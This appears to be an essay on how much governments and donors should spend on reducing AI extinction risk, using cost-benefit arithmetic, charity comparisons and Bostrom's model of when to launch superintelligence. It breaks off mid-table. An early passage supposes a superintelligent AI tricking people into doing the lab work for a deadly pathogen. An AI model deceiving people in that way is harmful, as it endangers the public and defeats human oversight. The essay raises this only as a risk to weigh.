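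An AI that improved very quickly inside a company would still have to act on the physical world. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that the whole process fails if one piece is out of place. If it were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answered that a superintelligent system could trick people into doing the laboratory work, but the biology would still be difficult. A pathogen that killed everyone would also have to reach isolated populations and defeat every attempt at quarantine, so a person can take the risk of an AI-assisted plague seriously and still think extinction very unlikely.

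Other skeptics object to putting any number on the danger. After an Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, Shendruk (2026) argued in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support the 10% figure. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable. International Business Times reports in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who considers 10% a reasonable estimate, admitted that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

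This objection works against anyone who presents 10% as a measurement, but it does not support 0.01%, which nobody has measured either. Skeptics who want a low number need an argument about how the world works, like Narayanan and Kapoor's. Someone who refuses to give any number still has to decide whether to regulate, and any decision treats the risk as either high enough to justify regulation or too low.

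### What survives at 10%, 1% and 0.01%

Suppose a program costs $1 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk that AI will kill everyone. The table shows the expected number of people now alive whom the program would save, using the survival shares above.

| Chance of extinction from AI | If it would come in 2035 | If it would come in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 million | 1.2 million |
| 1% | 760,000 | 120,000 |
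| 0.01% | 7,600 | 1,200 |

If a government values a life at $10 million, the program needs to save 100 people to be worth funding, and it does so in every case considered. Bednets would save 250,000 people for the same money. The program saves more people than bednets if the risk is 10%, whichever date is assumed. At 1% it saves more only if the danger is near, and at 0.01% it saves fewer on either date.

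These results depend heavily on the invented assumption that the program removes one hundredth of the risk. If it removed only one ten-thousandth, every figure would be a hundred times smaller. Bednets would beat the program in every cell, and at 0.01% the program would no longer meet the government's standard either. So someone who accepts the 10% estimate but doubts that anyone knows how to reduce the risk may end up closer to the skeptics than to others who give the same estimate.

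The case for delaying AI weakens quickly as the probability of extinction falls. A pause that removed a tenth of the risk of extinction in 2035 would save 76 million living people in expectation if the risk were 10%, but only 76,000 if it were 0.01%. Postponing a single major medical advance could easily cause more than 76,000 deaths.

Low estimates of extinction risk also change which safety work looks best. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The forecasters thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.01% therefore still has good reason to fund testing and more secure power grids, but much less reason to fund research that would matter only if AI became vastly more capable than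 people.

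## What governments should spend if only living people count

American agencies use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on safety. They compare a measure's cost with the dollar value they assign to preventing the deaths it is expected to prevent. Shulman and Thornley apply this analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, counting only American lives.

This argument has precedents. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge Richard Posner used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid disasters on this scale. Seth Baum argued in 2015 that nobody needs to appeal to the far future to motivate more work on preventing them.

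### The price of a statistical life

Agencies base the value of a statistical life on what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average, so the value is $7 million. Agencies get these figures from surveys and behavior, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

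Agencies also discount future benefits, partly because they could invest the money in the meantime and partly because people prefer benefits sooner. At 7% a year, the highest rate that the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use, a dollar of benefit counts as 51 cents if it arrives in ten years and about a tenth of a cent if it arrives in a century, so this method gives almost no weight to distant generations.

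### The $400 billion calculation

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI alignment. They project that a decade of this would cost less than $400 billion, and judge that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

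1. A global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in it. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's chance of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
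4. Suppose that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% reduces the benefit to $646 billion ($1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10).
5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. Their share is about $517 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost by about 60%, or by about 30% if only Americans alive in 2025 count. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values throughout, and they think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is a better estimate. At $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, a cut of that size makes the package worth $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times its cost. Neither calculation includes foreigners' lives or the benefit of preventing smaller disasters.

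The cautious version has little room for error. Health economists often put a dollar value on a year of healthy life instead of a whole life. At $100,000 a year, the package is worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite, it is worth half its cost.

A package can also pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its measures would fail on their own. A package that returns an average of $1.60 per dollar may include one measure that returns $10 and another that returns 20 cents. A government that follows cost-benefit analysis should drop the second measure.

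### AI's share of the budget

At most $10 billion of the $400 billion is for AI safety and governance. Pandemic measures account for about $300 billion, and nuclear measures for no more than about $10 billion. The itemized costs total $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion.

The pandemic measures would pay for themselves even if they prevented only outbreaks like COVID-19. By one estimate, that pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. The package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if all the AI spending were wasted, so the AI spending needs a separate test.

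On the cautious values, a life saved at the end of the decade is worth about $3.56 million today ($7 million ÷ 1.07^10). To justify $10 billion, the AI measures must save about 2,810 Americans in expectation, fewer than die on American roads in an average month. Since a global catastrophe would kill at least 181.5 million Americans, the break-even reduction in risk is

*$10 billion ÷ ($3.56 million × 181.5 million) ≈ 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000*

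If only Americans alive in 2025 count, it is 1 in 52,000.

Whether $10 billion could achieve this depends on how much risk there is to remove. The table assumes that the risk is the same in every decade of the century.

| Chance of AI catastrophe this century | Chance per decade | Share of the decade's risk that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ord's estimate) | 1.05% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
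| 0.1% | 0.01% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | More than all of it |

If the risk is 10%, spending $10 billion is worthwhile unless it does almost nothing to reduce that risk. At 1%, it is still a reasonable bet. At 0.1%, the spending would have to remove about a seventh of the risk to be worthwhile, and at 0.01%, even eliminating the risk would not justify the cost.

### If the inputs are ten times too high

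The 0.1-point reduction is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a very large set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and acknowledge that they don't have space to defend the claim fully.

The claimed cut of 0.1 percentage points looks modest because their estimate of the total risk is high. They combine Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war into a 17% risk over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. The cut would remove about an eighteenth of that decade's risk. If the risk were a tenth as large, the same cut would remove more than half of it, which is hard to believe.

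So a good deal depends on Ord's estimate, and Ord is a longtermist. Shulman and Thornley are hardly neutral either. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, and their chapter appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They also cite other estimates, including the 5% median from AI Impacts' 2022 survey of researchers. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which challenges leading arguments for existential risk from AI, notes that such doubts could make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive causes by comparison.

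Ord's 10% is also the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which could happen without killing anyone, but Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as the chance that AI kills at least 5 billion people. They explain why the risk of a deadly pandemic should be higher than Ord's figure for existential risk from pandemics, but they don't lower his figure for AI.

Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts provide a check that does not rely on Ord. Their median estimate is that, if AI progress is slow, AI has a 1% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, or about 0.4% per decade. Even if such a catastrophe killed only a tenth of Americans, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it removed about a fiftieth of the risk.

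The calculation multiplies its inputs, so the benefit falls tenfold whether the danger is a tenth as large or the measures remove a tenth as much of it. The last column of the table starts from Ord's estimate, with the assumption that $10 billion removes a hundredth of the AI risk in a decade.

| Inputs | $400 billion package, cautious values | $400 billion package, less cautious values | $10 billion for AI, cautious values |
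|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion | $68 billion |
| One input cut tenfold | $65 billion | $805 billion | $7 billion |
| Two inputs cut tenfold | $6 billion | $80 billion | $0.7 billion |

After one tenfold cut, the package fails badly with the cautious values but still returns twice its cost with the less cautious ones. The AI spending narrowly fails after one cut, and everything fails after two.

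### Jones's share of national income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones started from COVID-19 to ask what share of its income a society should spend. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP by reducing economic activity in the face of a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

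In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety. After about ten years they face a single chance of extinction, which is lower if people have spent more on safety. The person cares only about their own life, and should spend until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. This gives

*s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life*

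Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, and the elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggested at least 0.01 for the elasticity, 1% for the risk, and 180 years of average consumption (about $10 million) for the value of life. Multiplying these gives 1.8%. In dollars, 0.01 × 1% × $10 million is $1,000 per person. That is $330 billion for the country, close to the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package.

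The full model adds a curve for how spending reduces the risk:

*risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδ·e^(−αx)*

In this formula, *δ* is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of that risk that money can remove, *x* is the amount spent, and *α* sets how effective spending is. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones found that the best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk without spending is only 0.1%, the best policy is to spend nothing, because the first dollar buys only about 30 cents' worth of safety.

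Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

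These percentages are inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. With GDP of $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income in ten-year periods, but its value of life is 180 times one *year's* consumption, so it values a life at ten times the intended amount. If we put both in the same units and change nothing else, the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the best level is about 8% of GDP.

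Jones's headline figures only weakly support spending several percent of GDP on a 1% risk. They also don't refute the much smaller AI budget in Shulman and Thornley's package, because Jones assumed that safety is extremely expensive. On his baseline curve, the first $10 billion would reduce the risk by only about 1 in 900,000, far short of the 1 in 65,000 needed to break even. But Jones calibrated that curve to a whole year's GDP, so it is a poor guide to what the first 0.03% can do. Shulman and Thornley expect the first few billion to achieve much more, because the cheapest and most useful work is still undone. They estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on catastrophic AI risk.

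An economic model by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also supports very large spending. In their summary of *The Economics of p(doom)*, they add that in some cases a rational person would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI.

### Does the money buy safety?

All these calculations assume that safety spending makes people safer. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold) asked how much risk reduction Jones expected per dollar, and observed that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. For example, a method that makes AI more obedient may also make it more profitable and speed up its development.

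Even a modest chance of backfiring lowers a program's expected benefit. If a program has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by some amount and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain. With the cautious values, it would need to reduce the risk by 1 in 13,000 when it works to justify spending $10 billion.

Safety may also require society to give up much more than the research budget. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari questioned whether safety spending can be separated from decisions about the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect that pace. The economist Joshua Gans argued in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the danger from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and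 that society won't do so because AI is too valuable. If Gans is right, $10 billion of research would do little to reduce the risk, and safety would mainly require people to give up benefits of AI.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models this cost directly. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and building more capable systems. In one scenario, developing AI at full speed has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers that chance to 14%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. That would be a large benefit for a small loss, but Gan presents the numbers as conditional on the scenario, and the model assumes that safety research builds knowledge that lowers the danger.

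### What countries have been willing to pay

The value of a statistical life comes from decisions about small, separate risks such as car crashes. Applying it to extinction assumes that the death of everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Most longtermists think extinction is far worse than that sum, but Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, found that governments act as though it were less bad.

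Chevalier looked at asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimated that over ten years American planetary defense cut the chance of an impact wiping out the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000, at a cost she generously put at $3 billion. That is about $0.75 million per expected American life saved, a tenth of the value she took as Jones's benchmark. Only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not do this work at all, so public hostility does not explain the low spending. Chevalier suggested that people may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, or may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths it would involve.

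At $0.75 million a life, and with the other values kept cautious, the $400 billion package would be worth about $69 billion, and the AI measures would need to reduce the risk by about 1 in 7,000. But past spending shows what governments have been willing to do, which may not be what their citizens would want after thinking it through.

Free-riding is a stronger objection. Unlike a seat belt, which protects the person who buys it, research that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone on Earth, so each country has a reason to let others pay. Small countries have an especially weak case for acting alone. Chevalier notes that estimates of the value of a statistical life are about half as high in Europe as in the United States. A European country with a fifth of America's population would therefore get about a tenth of the benefit from the same package, or $65 billion in benefits for $400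 billion in spending. Shulman and Thornley propose that countries share the cost, but this requires an agreement that each of them will be tempted to break.

### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

Governments that counted future generations at full value would not have to worry about break-even points, but they would find almost any sacrifice worthwhile. A total based on trillions of future lives lacks the limit built into the value of a statistical life, which comes from what living people are willing to pay for their own safety.

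Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it followed this reasoning. It could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small existential risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents would be permanently cut off from the world and trained to rebuild civilization. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care, parks and the arts. Strict regulation could also deprive people of new cures.

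Shulman and Thornley call such a program "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place. They also think there are clear moral objections to forcing it on unwilling citizens. They object to using the value of future lives to set government budgets, but they are happy for longtermists to persuade citizens to pay voluntarily for things like refuges.

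Longtermists accused of having to support extreme policies can fairly reply that caring about future people does not require unlimited sacrifice. Someone may believe that foreigners matter as much as fellow citizens without thinking that the government should spend its entire budget abroad. But the limit on sacrifice then comes from some other principle, such as the rights of the living, and a finance ministry still needs to know how much to pay for a given reduction in risk, which it can calculate with cost-benefit analysis.

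Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting that number, because safety measures have steeply diminishing returns. Suppose there is a 1% risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens, and each of two measures would halve it. The first measure adopted removes 0.5 percentage points, but the second removes only 0.25. If governments already fund the best measures on the basis of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the extra ones that only a longtermist would fund have less risk left to remove.

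For AI, longtermism and ordinary cost-benefit analysis both support safety spending only if the work passes the cost-benefit test. If the risk is 0.1% this century and $10 billion would remove only a hundredth of that risk, a government that counts only its own living citizens should not spend the money, but a strong longtermist would still want to.

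## Whether AI safety beats other charities without the far future

Governments will pay millions of dollars to prevent one death, but donors can save a life for thousands through some charities. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), the money it sent to the Against Malaria Foundation for bednets in 2022–2024 saved one life for about every $5,500. GiveWell's three other top programs cost between $3,500 and $4,500 per life saved.

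The Department of Transportation's figure of $11.8 million is more than 2,000 times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. Many safety measures will cost somewhere between the two per life saved, so a person can consistently want Congress to fund AI safety and donors to buy nets.

### From the government's test to the donor's

Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI is a case in point. They counted only American lives, but a donor would count everyone:

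1. A global catastrophe kills 5 billion people, so cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation.
2. $400 billion ÷ 5 million = $80,000 per life.
3. If the cut is 0.5 points, the package saves 25 million lives, at $16,000 each.

The same package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved. That is less than the $3.56 million that a life saved in ten years is worth today on Shulman and Thornley's cautious values. For the donor, saving a life this way costs three to fifteen times as much as saving one with bed nets. To match nets, the package would have to cut the risk by about 1.45 percentage points, nearly four-fifths of the total risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade.

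Spending $10 billion on AI safety does more good than giving it to other charities if it removes a reasonable share of the danger. At about $5,000 per life, a donor could save 2 million people by giving the money to other charities. To save as many in expectation, the AI program must cut the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.04 percentage points (2 million ÷ 5 billion), or 1 in 2,500. The threshold for the American government was only 1 in 65,000. The donor's is higher because, although the donor counts about 27 times as many people as the government does, they will pay only about 1/700 as much to save each one.

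The table below shows how the donor's threshold changes when one assumption is changed at a time. The last column compares each threshold with a 1% risk, roughly what Ord's estimate for AI implies for one decade.

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed | Share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per life, 5 billion deaths | 0.04 points | 4% |
| The rival charity saves a life for $3,500 | 0.057 points | 5.7% |
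| AI would kill all 8 billion people | 0.025 points | 2.5% |
| AI would kill everyone, but in 2100, when 1.2 billion of today's people are alive | 0.17 points | 17% |
| The donor counts years of life | 0.06 points | 6% |
| The program has a 40% chance of doing equal harm | 0.2 points | 20% |

Counting years of life rather than lives favors bed nets because malaria mostly kills children under five. The table assumes that a rescued child gains 60 years and that the average victim of a catastrophe loses 40. If the risk of catastrophe over the decade is only 0.1%, the program in the first row must remove 40% of that risk, and it is hard to believe that spending $10 billion could do that.

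The amount of money that can be spent on nets is also limited. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so saving all of them at $5,500 each would cost $3.3 billion a year. Nobody could spend $400 billion on nets at that price. The comparison is useful for a donor who gives thousands or millions of dollars, but less useful for deciding how to spend a budget the size of a government's.

### Estimates that count only the living

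On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate how to do the most good with their money and careers, some contributors argue that ranking existential risk first may require caring about future people. They find it suspicious that people who give future lives full weight and people who give them none would recommend the same work. To test this, they compared rough estimates of the cost of saving a life, counting only people alive now.

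| Cause | Assumption | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $3 billion over 30 years removes a hundredth of a 10% risk | $375 |
| Engineered pandemics | $250 billion removes a hundredth of a 3% risk | $104,000, or $1,000 on an optimistic guess |
| Existential risk in general | $100 million to $1 billion removes 0.01 points | $125 to $1,250 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes a hundredth of a 40% risk of 5 billion deaths | $1,250 |
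| Bednets | GiveWell's figure at the time | $4,500 |
| Farm animals | About ten times as cost-effective as nets | $450 for the equivalent of a human life |

Taken at face value, the figures favor AI safety, which costs a twelfth as much as nets for the same benefit. The argument's conclusion is nonetheless that the two are roughly even, since most of these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The figure for AI relies on an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice. The figure for existential risk in general began as a proposal about what funders should be willing to pay, which does not show that the risk can be reduced at that price.

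The $375 estimate also assumes that everyone alive today is exposed to a whole century of risk. If rapid AI progress comes when the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted, only about half of the risk would reach people now alive. That raises the cost to about $770 per life. AI safety would still beat nets at today's price unless the money spent on it were less than a seventh as effective as 80,000 Hours thought.

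### The first billion and the hundredth

Funders tend to take the best projects first, so later money does less good. Several contributors to the same debate assumed logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. Suppose that every doubling after the first $1 billion cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, saving an expected 8 million living people.

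| Total spending rises | Cost per life in this step | Average cost per life since $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| From $1 billion to $2 billion | $125 | $125 |
| From $8 billion to $16 billion | $1,000 | $470 |
| From $32 billion to $64 billion | $4,000 | $1,300 |
| From $64 billion to $128 billion | $8,000 | $2,300 |
| From $128 billion to $256 billion | $16,000 | $4,000 |

Nets become the better buy at around $64 billion, but the average cost stays below $5,500 even at $256 billion. Someone who looked only at the average would keep giving to AI safety long after nets were the better buy. If each doubling removes only 0.01 points, every cost is ten times higher and nets become the better buy at about $8 billion.

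A donor needs to know how much others will spend on AI safety. If other funders will spend $100 billion over the coming decades and would have paid for the best projects anyway, a gift today mostly adds a less promising project that would otherwise have gone unfunded. An early gift is worth more if advanced AI is close, because money that arrives in 2040 can't pay for work that was needed in 2027.

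Some doubt that early spending on AI safety was ever especially cost-effective. A young field without settled methods may have no easy projects to fund, and it is unclear whether past work on AI risk has done more good than harm. GiveWell's figures are also averages for past grants, so the next bed net may cost more per life saved than earlier ones did.

### Is some AI work cheap enough to win anyway?

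Scott Alexander thought that AI safety beats other charities even without the far future. He calculated that a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction is worth about $30 million of ordinary charity, and expected that $30 million could buy a much larger cut. His $30 million figure is equivalent to $3 billion for a cut of 0.01 percentage points, only three times the upper price that the forum's table gives for existential risk in general. These estimates are too rough for anyone to be sure that money spent on AI safety would do much better than ordinary charity.

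A better argument for AI safety is that GiveWell chooses only among programs with strong evidence behind them. Many high-quality studies support malaria nets, but nobody can run a trial on preventing extinction. A donor who doesn't require strong evidence can choose from many more programs, and it would be surprising if none of them were better than GiveWell's top pick.

But the wider field also has much noisier estimates. If a hundred projects each save a life for $10,000, and an analyst's guesses are often wrong by a factor of ten, some projects will appear to save a life for $1,000. A donor who picks the ones that look cheapest will pick the analyst's worst underestimates. This is known as the optimizer's curse, and it is a reason to mark down the best-looking speculative projects before comparing them with bed nets.

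Supporters of a pause in AI development have claimed the lowest costs, around $1 per year of life. If $3 billion bought a one-year delay of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, 8 billion people would each gain a year for less than 40 cents. That assumes the catastrophe is certain without a pause and the campaign for a pause is certain to succeed. If the catastrophe and the campaign's success each have a 10% chance, a year of life costs about $38, which is still less than the roughly $90 for bed nets. If the campaign's chance is 1% and the catastrophe's is still 10%, the cost is about $380. None of these figures includes what living people would lose by waiting for the benefits of AI.

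### Chickens

Animal welfare may beat both. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* estimates that campaigns against cages help about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. The researchers combined an outside evaluator's figure with one from the campaigners themselves. They raised the campaigners' figure to allow for reforms that come sooner, then cut it by 70% because further money probably achieves less than past money did. They concede they still relied mostly on past averages.

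At that rate, the price of saving one child with nets would help 55,000 hens. Sixty years of human life is about 526,000 hours, so a donor should prefer the hens if keeping one hen out of a cage is worth more than about ten hours of a person's life. If the alternative is AI safety at $770 per life, the threshold is about two days. People's views on the worth of a hen differ by far more than the gap between these thresholds, so they are unlikely to agree on whether to prefer the hens.

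A strict version of the view that excludes future people also excludes most of these hens, because a farmed chicken lives two years at most and the reforms mainly help birds that hatch after the changes take effect. The case for animal charities therefore works only for a near-termist donor, who counts whoever is alive over the next few decades. Such a donor also has to consider that human extinction would end factory farming. Some contributors to the forum debate think this greatly weakens the near-term case for preventing extinction.

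### What the cross-cause models count

Davis observed in *Introducing Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that no group like GiveWell compares global health with animal welfare, let alone with AI risk. Rethink Priorities (2023) had built a model for this but called it inadequate for definitive comparisons. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a successor and a fund that follows its recommendations.

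The new model compares eight funds, including GiveWell's All Grants Fund, three animal funds and Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. For each fund, researchers estimate the benefits in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead, and how quickly returns fall as the fund grows. They then score the funds under 14 worldviews, which differ over animals, risk and the future. Finally, they divide an assumed $200 million among the funds in steps of $2 million. In the May version, animal welfare received 46% of the money.

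The model also cuts the estimated value of everything except AI work by 40%, because AI might kill the beneficiaries or make the work pointless. Davis chose the figure after asking several people informally. He said that raising the cut to 90% would shift little additional money to AI work, partly because many of the worldviews discount long shots.

This allocation is not a near-termist ranking, because worldviews that ignore everything more than 100 years away have only 30% of the weight in Rethink Priorities' baseline. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* explains that GiveWell's fund does well over the first 20 years, while some work on extinction risk scores in the trillions in distant periods, against thousands for near-term health programs. Even if a donor gave those distant scores a weight of one in a million, each trillion would still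 count as a million, far more than the thousands for health programs. The large scores also depend on the premise, which Thorstad disputed, that the present danger is temporary.

A later version in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* separates years of life saved from years lived by people born later, so a donor can run a cleaner test by setting the second to zero. The result would still depend on how much risk the AI fund removes, which the group lists among its uncertain assumptions. The group has received grants from Longview and from one of the animal funds it evaluates, though it says it assesses them independently.

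Even slight risk aversion is another reason to spread the money rather than put it all into AI, according to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*. One of the model's risk profiles discounts the best 2.5% of outcomes and ignores the top 0.1%. The $10 billion AI program that just matches nets would make a difference in only 0.04% of cases, so a donor who applied the same rule to the program's results would give it no credit.

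### How much risk the next dollar removes

For a donor who counts only people and accepts long odds, the ranking depends on how much the next $1 billion spent on AI safety would reduce the near-term risk of extinction, which nobody has measured. To match nets at $5,500 per life saved, that money must save about 182,000 people now alive in expectation, which means lowering the risk by about 1 in 44,000 in absolute terms. This is about one part in 4,400 of the risk if the risk is 10%, one part in 440 if it is 1%, and one part in 44 if it is 0.1%.

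Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum have guessed that $10 billion would lower the risk of extinction by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, or $125 to $1,250 per life saved. Shulman and Thornley's lower bound for their package works out at $80,000 per life, though most of that money goes to pandemics. AI safety is far more cost-effective than bed nets if the Forum guesses are right, but far less so if its returns are like those of the package.

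A donor does not have to be confident in the low figures to act on them. If there is a 20% chance that AI safety saves lives at $770 each and an 80% chance that it achieves nothing, the expected cost is $3,850 per life, still cheaper than nets. But if there is also a 20% chance that the work does equal harm, leaving a 60% chance that it achieves nothing, the expected benefit is zero.

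## Whether living people gain or lose from delay

Slowing AI down could harm living people in a way that most safety research would not. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of old age and disease. If advanced AI could prevent some of these deaths, delaying it would mean that more people die.

Someone who counts only people now alive may therefore want AI sooner, even at considerable risk. Bostrom raised this point briefly in *Astronomical Waste*, and it appears again in *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

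Bostrom (2026) quantified this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compared launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids the risk of dying in surgery but will die of the disease anyway.

### Now or never

Suppose that we must launch superintelligence now or never. Bostrom assumed that without it the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, he supposed, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

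*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. The general condition is

*x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)*

Here *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch, and *q₀* and *q₁* are the quality of life before and after. If life also becomes twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%.

The result depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

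### What a year of waiting costs

In practice, developers could also launch later, after more safety work. Bostrom's next model therefore lets the risk fall by a constant fraction each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Waiting one more year changes a person's prospects in three ways:

1. They may die during the year and miss the launch. That costs them the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is *m₀ × (1 − p)*, where *p* is the current risk from launching.
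2. If the launch later kills them, they have at least had another year of ordinary life. Compared with a prize of 1,400 years, this is worth 1/1,400, which is *m₁*.
3. The launch becomes safer, so their chance of the long life rises by the amount that the risk falls.

Rearranging Bostrom's formula shows that another year's delay pays when

*yearly cut in risk > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁*

As a rule of thumb, if the risk is low, a year's delay must lower it by roughly the share of people who die in a year for living people to gain.

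Bostrom used an annual death rate of 2.5%, which follows from assuming 40 years of remaining life and the same chance of death every year. The actual rate is 0.78%, since 170,000 of the world's 8 billion people die each day, or about 62 million a year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old, but a constant rate places many of those deaths earlier. At 2.5% a year, a fifth of humanity would die in the next nine years, compared with about 7% at the actual rate.

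The table gives the smallest cut in risk, in percentage points, that would make one year's delay worthwhile.

| Yearly chance of death | If launching now has a 10% risk | If launching now has a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (a healthy 20-year-old) | Any cut | Any cut |
| 0.78% (the world's actual rate) | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's assumption) | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 5% (someone old or seriously ill) | 4.4 points | 2.4 points |

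A healthy 20-year-old loses nothing by waiting a year, because their chance of dying that year is already as low as superintelligence is supposed to make it. For someone with a 5% chance of dying this year, the delay would have to improve safety much more to be worthwhile.

For the world as a whole, if the risk is 10% and people die at the actual rate, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about a year and a half. In 2003, Bostrom counted all the lives that might ever exist and found that the same cut was worth a delay of over 10 million years.

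### How long to wait

Developers should keep waiting until the yearly cut in risk no longer exceeds the break-even amount. In the model, the best wait is

*(1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]*

where *p₀* is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which it falls. With a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best wait is eight months. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

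Bostrom then added features that make the model more realistic. The table gives results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
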